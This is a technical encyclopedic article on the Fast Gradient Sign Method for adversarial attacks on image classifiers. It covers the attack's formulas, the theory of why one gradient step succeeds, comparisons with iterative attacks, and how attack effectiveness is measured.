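# The Fast Gradient attack on trained classifiers: how quickly it causes errors, and what the benchmarks show

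## Evasion attacks and the Fast Gradient rule

The Fast Gradient attack is a method for making a trained classifier give wrong answers. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog". For a single input, the attack calculates whether raising or lowering each of the input's numbers would make the classifier do worse, then changes them all in those directions once, by a small fixed amount. An altered photograph often looks unchanged to a person. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the method at Google in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and researchers still include it when they compare attacks, as in *Testing the limits* (2025). Researchers disagree about how good it is, because it produces errors very quickly but may miss errors that slower attacks find.

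### Loss, gradient and input

A classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, such as one per pixel for a greyscale image. It uses these to compute a score for each category and picks the category with the highest score. The scores also depend on the model's parameters, a second set of numbers that developers set by training. They choose a loss function, a formula whose value falls as the correct category's score rises relative to the others. Then they repeatedly adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on a large collection of labelled examples.

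To know which way to adjust, they use a gradient. A gradient lists, for each number that one could change, how fast the loss would rise if that number went up slightly. In training the numbers are the parameters, θ, and each update has the form

θ ← θ − η · ∇θ L

where L is the loss, ∇θ L is its gradient with respect to the parameters, and η is a small step size. The minus sign makes the loss fall.

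The loss also depends on the input, so it has a gradient with respect to the input, written ∇x L, with one component per feature. If a pixel's component is +3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses this gradient to change the input so that the loss rises. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Umeå University in Sweden, Meyers (2025) contrasts this with training, which lowers the loss by changing the parameters.

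### Attacks on a finished model

This makes the method an evasion attack, which changes an input to a trained model in use to cause a wrong prediction, without changing the model itself. Poisoning, the other well-known way to make a classifier fail, tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of work on such attacks, notes that evasion is convenient in practice because an attacker can work on each input separately.

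Much of the framework for evasion comes from Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. Their main test case was a detector of malicious PDF files. They described an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The attacker can modify the inputs to the trained model but not the training data, and each modified input must stay within a maximum distance of the original. How distance is measured depends on the application. A spammer, for example, can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning.

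Biggio and colleagues started from the case most favourable to the attacker, which they called perfect knowledge: the attacker knows the features, the type of classifier and the trained model. This is now usually called white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. Meyers contrasts this with black-box access, where the attacker sees only the model's outputs, and uses grey-box access for anything in between.

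The Fast Gradient attack requires white-box access to a model, but not necessarily the victim's. An attacker without access to the victim's model can train a substitute and attack that, hoping the altered inputs also fool the original. Biggio and colleagues considered this case, which they called limited knowledge. According to *Wild Patterns*, the same method works on decision trees and random forests, which are not differentiable and so have no gradient to follow.

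### How large a change is

An evasion attack is only meaningful if the change to the input is limited, because otherwise the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm and stated units. A norm is a rule for combining a list of changes into a single size, and three norms matter here.

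- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

The same change can have very different sizes under these rules. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), gives a change with an L∞ size of 0.25, an L2 size of 7 and an L1 size of 196.

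Units cause just as much confusion, because a value such as ε = 0.1 means very little unless its units are given. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with ε = 0.007, which in that model's internal units corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. On MNIST they used 0.25, and justified this large value by arguing that the digits are essentially black and white and that people can still read them easily. In one paper in his thesis, Meyers rescales the data so that ε = 1 means one standard deviation.

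### The rule

Before 2014 the established way to find such inputs was to run a general-purpose optimiser on each one. It worked reliably, but Goodfellow and colleagues noted that its expense had made it impractical to train models on the results. They replaced the search with a formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇x L(x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label and x′ the altered input. The sign function replaces each positive component of the gradient with +1 and each negative one with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. The attack is called the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM.

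The Fast Gradient rule uses the sign of the gradient because it treats the loss as linear close to x. Whether this is reasonable for a neural network is a theoretical question. Under this assumption, each feature contributes to the rise in loss independently, in proportion to how far it moves. If every feature may move by at most ε, the loss therefore rises most when each one moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient component. The size of the component doesn't affect how far the feature moves, so a pixel that hardly affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it a great deal.

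Under a different norm the same reasoning gives a different step. With an L2 budget, the attacker moves along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε:

x′ = x + ε · ∇x L / ‖∇x L‖₂

When the L1 norm of the perturbation is limited to ε, the best step changes only the feature whose gradient component is largest in absolute value, and changes it by the full ε. A common alternative divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute components and multiplies by ε. This also stays within the limit, but it generally increases the loss less. The whole family of attacks is called the Fast Gradient Method (FGM).

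*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) gives the FGSM formula as ε times the raw gradient, without the sign function. Taken literally, this makes ε a multiplier rather than a limit on the size of the change, which then depends on how steep the loss is at that input.

All these versions are untargeted: any wrong answer will do. To push the model towards a particular wrong label t, the attacker computes the loss as if t were correct and steps downhill:

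x′ = x − ε · sign(∇x L(x, t))

The targeted and untargeted steps are normally the same when there are only two classes, because there is just one wrong class to aim for, but they can differ a good deal when there are ten or a hundred.

Running the attack takes four operations:

1. Pass x forward through the model and compute the loss.
2. Pass backward from the loss to the input by backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies the gradients in training. This yields ∇x L.
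3. Take the signs, multiply by ε and add the result to x.
4. Clip the result to valid values, so that a pixel at 1.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1.

One more forward pass shows whether the prediction has changed. If the original input was valid, clipping never makes the change to the input larger, because it only moves features back towards their original values. Clipping is optional in the CleverHans library, which Papernot and colleagues document. Outside images, keeping an input valid can require more than keeping each feature within a range. Biggio and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot feasibly remove content from a malicious PDF, and that adding content may change several features at once.

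### A three-feature example

A linear classifier with three features and weights (2, −3, 1) multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get a score. It predicts class A if the score is above zero and class B if it is below. The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) belongs to class A. Its score is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the classifier labels it correctly.

The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights. For a class A input, the loss falls as the score rises, so the gradient of the loss points the opposite way. With the logistic loss, a common choice, it is about (−0.76, 1.13, −0.38). The attack keeps only the signs, (−1, +1, −1), which are the same for any loss that falls as the score rises.

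With ε = 0.1, the input becomes (0.4, 0.3, 0.0). The new score is 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.0 = −0.1, so the classifier now outputs B. Each feature moved by only 0.1, but the score fell by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Of the eight ways to move all three features up or down by exactly 0.1, only this one changes the class, so random noise of the same size would usually fail to change it.

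The other norms, at the same nominal ε, do not flip it:

| Norm | Step at ε = 0.1 | New score | ε at which the score reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | −0.10 | 0.083 |
| L2 | (−0.053, +0.080, −0.027) | 0.13 | 0.134 |
| L1 | (0, +0.1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.167 |

This does not make the L∞ attack better, because an L∞ budget of 0.1 permits more change than an L2 or L1 budget of 0.1.

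In the same example, a step of 0.2 would push the third feature to −0.1. If valid features lie between 0 and 1, clipping would return it to 0, and the score would end at −0.6 instead of −0.7.

### Why one step needs no projection

Fast Gradient doesn't need to check whether the altered input is still within the maximum distance, as iterative attacks do. Its single sign step moves each feature by ε or not at all, so the step's L∞ size cannot exceed ε. A single L2 or L1 step of the right length also stays within the limit. The survey *Safety-critical computer vision* (Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth, 2023) therefore wrongly attributes the word "fast" to the absence of this check.

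The limit matters only when the attack repeats the step. In the example above, two steps of 0.1 would move the first two features by 0.2 each, twice the budget. An iterative attack therefore needs projection, which moves any input outside the budget back to the nearest point within it. The 2013 algorithm of Biggio and colleagues already did this, taking steps of fixed length and projecting only when the distance exceeded the maximum. One of the papers in the thesis by Meyers lists a number of iterations among the settings of FGM. If that number is above one, an attack that keeps the full step size and doesn't project can exceed the stated budget.

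The attack is fast because it computes only one gradient. An attack with ten gradient steps computes ten, and projection adds almost no computation.

### The rival attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard iterative attack. It takes many smaller gradient steps and, after each one, projects the input back into the allowed perturbation budget. Papernot and colleagues describe a version that restarts from many points within the budget to explore more of the loss surface. PGD's running time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

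The Carlini-Wagner attack uses an optimiser to search for a small change to the input that causes an error. A constant sets the balance between keeping the change small and causing the error. Papernot and colleagues call it quite powerful but often much slower than other attacks.

DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the input and moves the input towards the closest one, repeating as necessary. It is designed to find the smallest L2 change that causes any error, and cannot be used to target a chosen class.

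The pixel and threshold attacks do not use gradients. Both use differential evolution, a search that keeps and recombines the most promising of many candidate changes. The pixel attack limits how many pixels change, and the threshold attack limits how much any pixel's value may change.

HopSkipJump uses only the classifier's predicted labels. It finds a point on the boundary between two classes by binary search, estimates the gradient there from the labels of many random nearby points, takes a step, and repeats the process.

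DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest change that works, whereas Fast Gradient makes the largest change it is allowed, even when a smaller one would work. Any ranking of these methods therefore depends on what it measures. In *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) judged attacks by errors and time, and chose Fast Gradient for their study of how computing hardware affects robustness. The paper, which Meyers reprints in his thesis, cites prior research as having shown that the method is "consistently the most effective at inducing a large number of failures" and that it does so "in a small amount of time".

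## Theory: why one gradient step can be enough

In symbols, the linear approximation behind the Fast Gradient rule is:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

Here δ is the change to the input x, and g is the gradient of the loss at x. The dot product g · δ multiplies each component of g by the matching component of δ and adds the results. If the loss were exactly linear, no attack within the budget could increase it more than a single gradient step does.

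Goodfellow and colleagues claimed on this basis that one step is often enough to fool a neural network, and that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Later work supports the first claim much better than the second.

### The best step for a linear loss

The attacker aims to maximize g · δ while keeping the size of δ within ε. The formulas given earlier do this for each norm, and the gain from each step is easy to calculate.

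- **L∞.** Feature i can add at most ε|gᵢ|, and the sign step reaches this maximum for every feature at once. The total is ε‖g‖₁, or ε times the gradient's L1 norm.
- **L2.** The dot product equals ‖g‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two. The cosine is largest when δ points along g, which gives ε‖g‖₂.
- **L1.** Each unit of movement spent on feature i adds |gᵢ|, so spending all of ε on the feature with the largest component gives the most, ε‖g‖∞.

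For logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the sign step is exactly the most damaging change within the L∞ budget. The loss is curved, but it always rises as the correct class's score falls, so the step that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. In the earlier three-feature example, with ε = 0.1, the linear approximation underestimates the rise in loss (0.23 instead of 0.27) but still gives the best step.

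### Why random noise does so much less

Suppose a linear model has 784 features, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. With ε = 0.1, the attack shifts the score by 0.01 through each feature. All the shifts are in the same direction, so the score moves by 7.84.

Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.1 has the same L∞ size, and each pixel again shifts the score by 0.01. But these shifts go in both directions and mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. The attack moves the score by 28 times that standard deviation, and only one of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible noise patterns would match it.

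The attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of features, n, while the typical effect of noise grows only as √n. When all the weights are equally large, the attack's effect is therefore √n times the typical effect of noise. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 features, it would be about 388 times as large.

More generally, the advantage is ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂, which depends on how evenly the gradient is spread. If its components follow a bell curve around zero, the ratio is about 0.8√n, or 22 for an MNIST digit. If the model relies on a single feature, the ratio is 1, and random noise does as well as the attack half the time.

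### The first experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on several kinds of model. A softmax classifier is a linear model with one score per class. A maxout network is a neural network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. A radial basis function (RBF) network is far from linear because it responds strongly only to inputs close to particular points. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

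| Model | Data | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Without an attack, the logistic regression misclassified 1.6% of its digits, and a maxout network misclassified about 1%. The CIFAR-10 budget is on a different scale from the others because that data had a standard deviation of about 0.5 after preprocessing, so ε = 0.1 was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

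Random noise was a poor substitute for the attack in training too. Maxout networks trained on digits with random noise of size ε still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of Fast Gradient examples, depending on the kind of noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues also moved a single image of a 4 along the attack direction by varying ε. The network's class scores were nearly piecewise linear in ε, and it misclassified the image over a wide range of ε. This is evidence against an earlier suggestion that adversarial examples occur in tiny, scattered pockets, since a step of fixed length would usually miss a pocket.

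These results show that moving in the gradient's direction often causes an error. They are weaker evidence that the loss is linear along that direction, because a curved loss that kept rising would give the same error rates. The RBF result is also ambiguous. Goodfellow and colleagues stressed the model's very low confidence in its mistakes, but the attack still fooled this strongly non-linear model more than half the time.

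### Proofs for networks with random weights

Theorists have since proved that a single gradient step works on neural networks with random weights, as they have before training. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and a single output, whose sign gives the class. Each of the k hidden units takes a weighted sum of the d input features and applies a fixed non-linear activation function. The input has length √d, so a typical feature has a size of about 1.

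For activation functions that are smooth, the proof depends on how three quantities behave as d grows:

- The output stays at roughly constant size.
- The gradient's length also stays roughly constant.
- The gradient changes by only about 1/√d for each unit of distance moved.

A step of constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to push the output past zero, and the gradient hardly changes over that distance. The step is tiny compared with the input's length of √d. Bubeck and colleagues also show that if the gradient changes by at most 10% within the step's length, the output moves by between 90% and 110% of the linear prediction.

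For smooth activation functions, the theorem requires the width k to grow more slowly than exponentially in d. For the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, k must also be somewhat larger than d. In experiments on 100 random networks, with 100 inputs for each, a gradient step changed the sign of the output for every input once d and k exceeded 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way at larger sizes. However, the step size in these experiments was the smallest that worked for each input, whereas Fast Gradient fixes ε in advance.

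Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, provided no layer is vastly wider than another. The step is again about 1/√d of the input's length, but the constants in the proof grow exponentially with depth. Some limit on depth is necessary because, if the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random network computes a nearly constant function and no small change to the input can change its classification.

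Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed a much broader class of activation functions. They did this by proving that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, the only direction the attack uses, rather than in every direction around the input, as earlier proofs did.

All three theorems concern L2 steps along the raw gradient, not the sign step, but the gap is small. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in many standard architectures the L1 norm of the gradient grows as √d before training. A sign step of size ε changes the output by about ε‖g‖₁, so if the output stays at constant size, the ε needed to flip it shrinks as 1/√d. That step has constant L2 length, so Bubeck and colleagues' bound on how much the gradient changes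 also covers it.

A much larger gap in the theory is its limited coverage of trained networks. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Montanari and Wu cite a proof that two-layer ReLU networks remain vulnerable after training, but it applies only when the number of training examples is at most about √d, which is 28 for MNIST's 784 input features. MNIST has 60,000 training examples.

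### When one step falls short

A better approximation of the loss adds a second-order term:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. For a sign step, write δ = εs, where s = sign(g). The predicted rise in loss is then

ε‖g‖₁ + ½ ε² sᵀHs

If sᵀHs is positive, the loss rises by more than the linear estimate. If it is negative, the increase in loss peaks at ε = ‖g‖₁ / |sᵀHs| and falls back to zero at twice that ε.

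Suppose a model has two features, and changing them by δ₁ and δ₂ raises the loss by 2δ₁ + δ₂ − 15δ₁δ₂. The gradient at the start is (2, 1), so Fast Gradient increases both features. With ε = 0.1, this raises the loss by 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15. Increasing the first feature and decreasing the second by the same amount would raise it by 0.25. If the model makes an error once the loss has risen by 0.2, Fast Gradient fails to cause an error that another change of the same size would cause.

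PGD reaches the best point in ten steps of 0.025. It starts by increasing both features, but after three steps the second component of the gradient has turned negative, so PGD begins decreasing that feature. A larger budget does not help Fast Gradient. At ε = 0.2, its single step ends at a point where the loss is no higher than at the start.

In the random networks with smooth activation functions, the Hessian shrinks as 1/√d, so curvature stops being a problem in high dimensions. No such guarantee exists for trained networks, and some defences make the loss curve sharply around each input, a form of gradient masking.

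### Measuring linearity along the attack

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear explanation directly. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every region that a straight line between two inputs passes through. They applied it to lines from an image to a Fast Gradient version that the network misclassified.

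The line between the two inputs crossed many linear regions, so the network was not strictly linear along it. In one set of normally trained networks, the attack direction typically crossed more regions than a random direction did, with a median ratio of 1.36, although the ratio was 0.99 or less for a quarter of the lines.

Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that crossing many regions would matter little if the network had nearly the same slope in all of them. So they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average difference of more than 250%. They concluded that the explanation's basic assumption is false.

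This is good evidence that the gradient at x describes the path poorly. It doesn't show that the gradient is a poor guide to where errors are. The rise in loss depends only on the part of the gradient that points along the step:

L(x + δ) − L(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇L(x + tδ) · δ dt

The gradient can change greatly in other directions without affecting this integral. It can also change in a way that helps the attacker. If it grew to 3.5 times its original length without turning, it would differ from the original by 250%, and the step would do more damage. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured lines that ended in an error, so their data contain many cases in which one step worked even though the network was far from linear along the line.

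Networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines than ordinary networks, so they were more linear. This counts against the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear model can resist small changes if its gradient is small, because the attacker gains only ε‖g‖₁.

### Why the errors are nearby

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, raised a different objection to the linear explanation. They accept that the attack's effect on a linear score grows in proportion to the number of features, but argue that the score grows too if the pixels and weights keep the same distribution, so the ratio of the effect to the score stays constant.

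They checked this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, on each size. Making the classifier mislabel 99% of the test digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Averaged over the pixels, the change was about 0.16 in both cases, so the large images were no easier to attack even though they had 51 times as many features.

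The 784-feature example is compatible with this, because it compares the attack with noise and not with the original score. Whether the attack causes an error depends on how the score grows. When the weights are random, the contributions of different pixels mostly cancel, so the score grows only as √n and the attack overtakes it. Training aligns the weights with the images, and the score can then grow as fast as the attack's effect, so the theorems about random networks do not settle the question for trained ones.

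Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples, which shows that linearity alone is not sufficient to produce them. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half. To change the classification, an attacker moving along the gradient has to turn the right half from black to grey and then towards white, and by then the image actually belongs to the other class.

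In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) build this distinction into their theory by counting only attacks that leave the true class unchanged. They derive exact formulas for the limit of high dimensions. In their results, how having many parameters relative to the data affects vulnerability depends on the regime and on how one measures vulnerability.

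Tanay and Griffin propose boundary tilting, instead of linearity, as the explanation for adversarial examples. Real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can put large weights on the directions with little variation with almost no effect on its accuracy, but this tilts its boundary very close to the data.

Suppose two classes have a first feature of −1 and +1, and a second feature that varies by only about 0.001 around zero. Classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (1, 100) both separate the classes, because the second feature contributes only about 0.1 to the second classifier's score. An attacker must move an input by 1 to change the first classifier's answer, but by only about 0.01 to change the second's. Tanay and Griffin found that weak regularisation, meaning little penalty on complicated solutions during training, allows the decision boundary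 to tilt in this way.

Fast Gradient works perfectly on the tilted classifier because the boundary is flat and the gradient points straight at it. Tilting brings the boundary close, and one step can then reach it if the gradient points roughly towards it. The attack can therefore succeed even if linearity is not why networks are vulnerable.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) reopened the question of input dimension in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They trained 192 networks on three image collections at four resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. The average squared change per pixel that an attacker needed for a 90% success rate fell as resolution rose. It fell tenfold for one classifier of vegetable seeds built on the image model CLIP.

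This result differs from Tanay and Griffin's, but the tests also differed. Tanay and Griffin stretched small digits, which adds pixels without adding detail, and attacked linear models. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large images and attacked deep networks. Because they used an iterative attack with very small steps, their result shows that errors lie closer to the input as resolution rises, but it doesn't show that one step can find them. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

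The same study weakens a family of theorems that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions. These theorems assume that each class spreads fairly evenly through the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that real classes occupy a tiny share of that space, and that the share shrinks at least exponentially as pixels are added. When they put their estimates into one such theorem, its lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example was negative, and therefore uninformative.

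In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) attribute adversarial examples to the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of image space, whereas real images of a class extend in about 10 by the same measure. A set with so many dimensions passes close to almost any image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attack better, as this explanation predicts, but the correlation does not establish the cause.

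Salvatore and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. They also point out that iterative attacks succeed more often than Fast Gradient, which is hard to reconcile with the linear explanation. If the loss were exactly linear, the extra steps would add nothing. The difference in success rate on a particular model therefore shows how much the attacker loses by stopping after one step.

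## How effectiveness is measured: time, perturbation budget and number of samples

Taking one step causes fewer classification errors than taking many, but it is faster. Which approach is more effective therefore depends on whether a researcher counts errors per input or errors per second.

### Three measures of the same attack

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, give exact definitions of the two most common measures. Adversarial accuracy covers all N test inputs:

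adversarial accuracy = (inputs classified correctly under attack) / N

The attack success rate, for an untargeted attack, covers only the M inputs that the model classified correctly beforehand:

attack success rate = (inputs classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it) / M

Neither involves time. The failure rate does, and Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, define it as

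failure rate = misclassifications / Δt

where Δt is a time interval.

Suppose a model classifies 100 inputs correctly, and we run two attacks to change its answers, one using a single gradient step and the other using ten.

| | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs fooled | 80 | 95 |
| Time taken | 0.1 s | 1 s |
| Adversarial accuracy | 20% | 5% |
| Attack success rate | 80% | 95% |
| Failure rate | 800 errors per second | 95 errors per second |

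Ten steps do better on accuracy and success rate, but one step does better on failure rate, by a factor of more than eight. An attacker with unlimited inputs and only one second would choose the single step, which can process 1,000 inputs in that time and fool the classifier on about 800. With only these 100 inputs, the single-step attack finishes in a tenth of a second with 80 errors, and the attacker has no more inputs to try in the remaining time.

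An attacker can also combine the one-step and ten-step attacks. Running one step on all 100 inputs, then ten steps on the 20 that are still classified correctly, takes 0.3 seconds. This finds every error that the ten-step attack alone would have found, so it causes at least 95 errors, or about 317 per second.

The failure rate comes from safety engineering. In their 2023 survey, Meyers and colleagues point to standards that limit failures per hour of operation, and argue that checking such limits by accuracy alone would take at least ten million test samples. An attack produces many failures from a small sample, so they use it to estimate an upper bound. But the rate is measured per second of attack computation rather than per second of operation, so a faster processor raises it for every attack and a slower model lowers it, even when the model is equally easy to fool.

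The result also depends on which time is counted. The survey divides by the total time needed to classify all the samples. Taken literally, this excludes the time spent computing the attack, so one-step and ten-step attacks rank exactly as they do by number of errors. The 2024 paper records attack time and prediction time separately. *AttackBench* (2024) limits the number of forward and backward passes each attack may make instead of using time.

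### The break-even point

An attack with k steps of PGD needs k forward and backward passes through the network, as *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) points out. Let t be the time for one such pair of passes on one input, and let s₁ and sₖ be the success rates of the two attacks. On inputs that the model classified correctly, the failure rates are

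one step: s₁ / t

k steps: sₖ / (k · t)

The single step has the higher failure rate whenever

s₁ > sₖ / k

In the example, the Fast Gradient attack needs to succeed on more than 9.5% of the inputs, and it succeeds on 80%. Since sₖ cannot exceed 100%, a success rate above 1/k is always enough. That threshold is 10% against a ten-step attack and 1% against a hundred-step attack.

Fast Gradient easily clears these thresholds. Dong and colleagues ran it on a network trained to resist PGD, and their accuracy figures imply that it fooled about 36% of the CIFAR-10 images that the network had classified correctly. An attack that takes three times as long could not match its failure rate even if it fooled every image. Fast Gradient is therefore nearly guaranteed a higher failure rate than attacks with many steps, however many errors it misses.

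### What shifts the break-even point

The derivation assumes that time is proportional to the number of steps. Every attack also has costs that do not grow with the steps, such as moving data to the processor and classifying the altered input to see whether the attack worked. If these overheads take as long as c gradient computations per input, the condition becomes

s₁ > sₖ · (1 + c) / (k + c)

If a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass, the final check takes half as long as a gradient computation, so c = 0.5 when there is no other overhead. The success rate that guarantees the Fast Gradient attack causes errors at least as quickly as a ten-step attack then rises from 10% to 14%. If the overheads take as long as nine gradient computations, it rises to 53%.

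Meyers and colleagues timed whole batches and divided by the number of samples. This reduces timing noise but makes the result depend on batch size, because some overheads are fixed per batch and add less time per sample as the batch grows. They also note that even a fast attack takes at least as long as a prediction.

Early stopping lets the iterative attack cause errors faster. Suppose the ten-step attack stops as soon as it fools an input, after three steps on average, and uses all ten steps on the five inputs it cannot fool. It then takes 335 steps instead of 1,000 and causes 284 errors per second instead of 95. The single-step attack now needs a success rate above 28% to be faster. Checking for success at each step adds almost no computation, because the forward pass for the next gradient already gives the current prediction. When inputs run together in a batch, though, stopping early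 saves time only if the program removes the finished inputs.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that DeepFool ran much faster than most of its rivals because it is designed mainly to find an error quickly. This makes it a stronger competitor on failure rate than an attack that always completes a fixed number of steps.

Errors per second is the wrong measure for some goals. Someone who writes a malicious program needs that particular program to get past the detector, and fooling the detector on 800 other inputs doesn't help. Fast Gradient is deterministic, so if it fails on an input at a given ε, running it again will fail too. Such an attacker should use the attack most likely to succeed in the time available, and time is rarely the obstacle. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that there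 are few reasonable scenarios in which an attacker can compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

Speed matters far more in adversarial training, where developers compute fresh attacks on the training data over and over.

### Errors that were there before the attack

Meyers and colleagues' failure rate counts every misclassification, including those the model would make without an attack, and this can badly distort a ranking of attacks. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 inputs wrong without any attack, and the two attacks have the same success rates and times as before. A third "attack" simply classifies the unmodified inputs, which takes 0.05 seconds.

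| | All errors | Errors per second | New errors | New errors per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| One step | 84 | 840 | 64 | 640 |
| Ten steps | 96 | 96 | 76 | 76 |

An attack that does nothing has an uncorrected failure rate four times that of the ten-step attack. More generally, if the model's error rate without an attack is at least 1/k, a single step has at least as high an uncorrected failure rate as k steps, even if it fools the model on no inputs. On a model with 90% benign accuracy, Fast Gradient therefore cannot have a lower uncorrected rate than a ten-step attack. The rate can be corrected by counting only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and dividing that number by the time.

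The correction also affects comparisons between models. Dong and colleagues ran Fast Gradient at ε = 8/255 on the network trained to resist PGD and on a network with certified robustness, whose training method yields a proof that it withstands small changes. The certified network was much less accurate before the attack. The last two rows below assume that the attack corrected none of the original mistakes.

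| | PGD-trained network | Certified network |
|---|---|---|
| Benign accuracy | 87.3% | 66.3% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 56.0% | 36.6% |
| Errors under attack, per 100 images | 44.0 | 63.4 |
| New errors, per 100 images | 31.3 | 29.7 |
| Attack success rate | 36% | 45% |

The certified network has far more total errors than the other network, but the attack added slightly fewer errors to it. The attack's success rate is still higher on the certified network because that network classified fewer inputs correctly before the attack.

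Researchers do not always say which version they mean. Carlini and colleagues note that only some papers require the model to have classified the original input correctly. For tests of language models, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) finds that the meaning of "attack success rate" also differs, both between studies and within them.

### Curves of success against budget

All of these measures change with ε, so many researchers plot a curve instead of reporting a single number. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) defines the ideal curve as the share of inputs, at each value of ε, that the model classifies correctly under every possible change of size ε or less. A curve measured with a real attack can only match or overestimate the ideal one, because the attack may miss changes within the budget that would cause errors.

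The computation needed to draw the curve of error rate against ε depends on the attack. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest change that causes an error, so one run per input gives the whole curve. The error rate at each ε is the share of inputs whose change is no larger than ε. PGD works within a fixed budget and has to run again for each ε. Fast Gradient uses the same direction at every ε, so one gradient per input is enough for the whole curve, and each further budget needs only a forward pass. Timing the attack separately at each ε therefore overstates the time needed for the whole curve.

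A larger budget should never make an attack less successful, and Carlini and colleagues treat a falling success rate as a sign that the attack is flawed. With Fast Gradient, the rate can fall simply because the step overshoots, as in the earlier two-feature example. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by searching for the smallest ε that works on each image and counting the image as fooled at every larger budget. The success rate then never falls as the budget grows, but the attack being measured is a little stronger than one step of fixed size.

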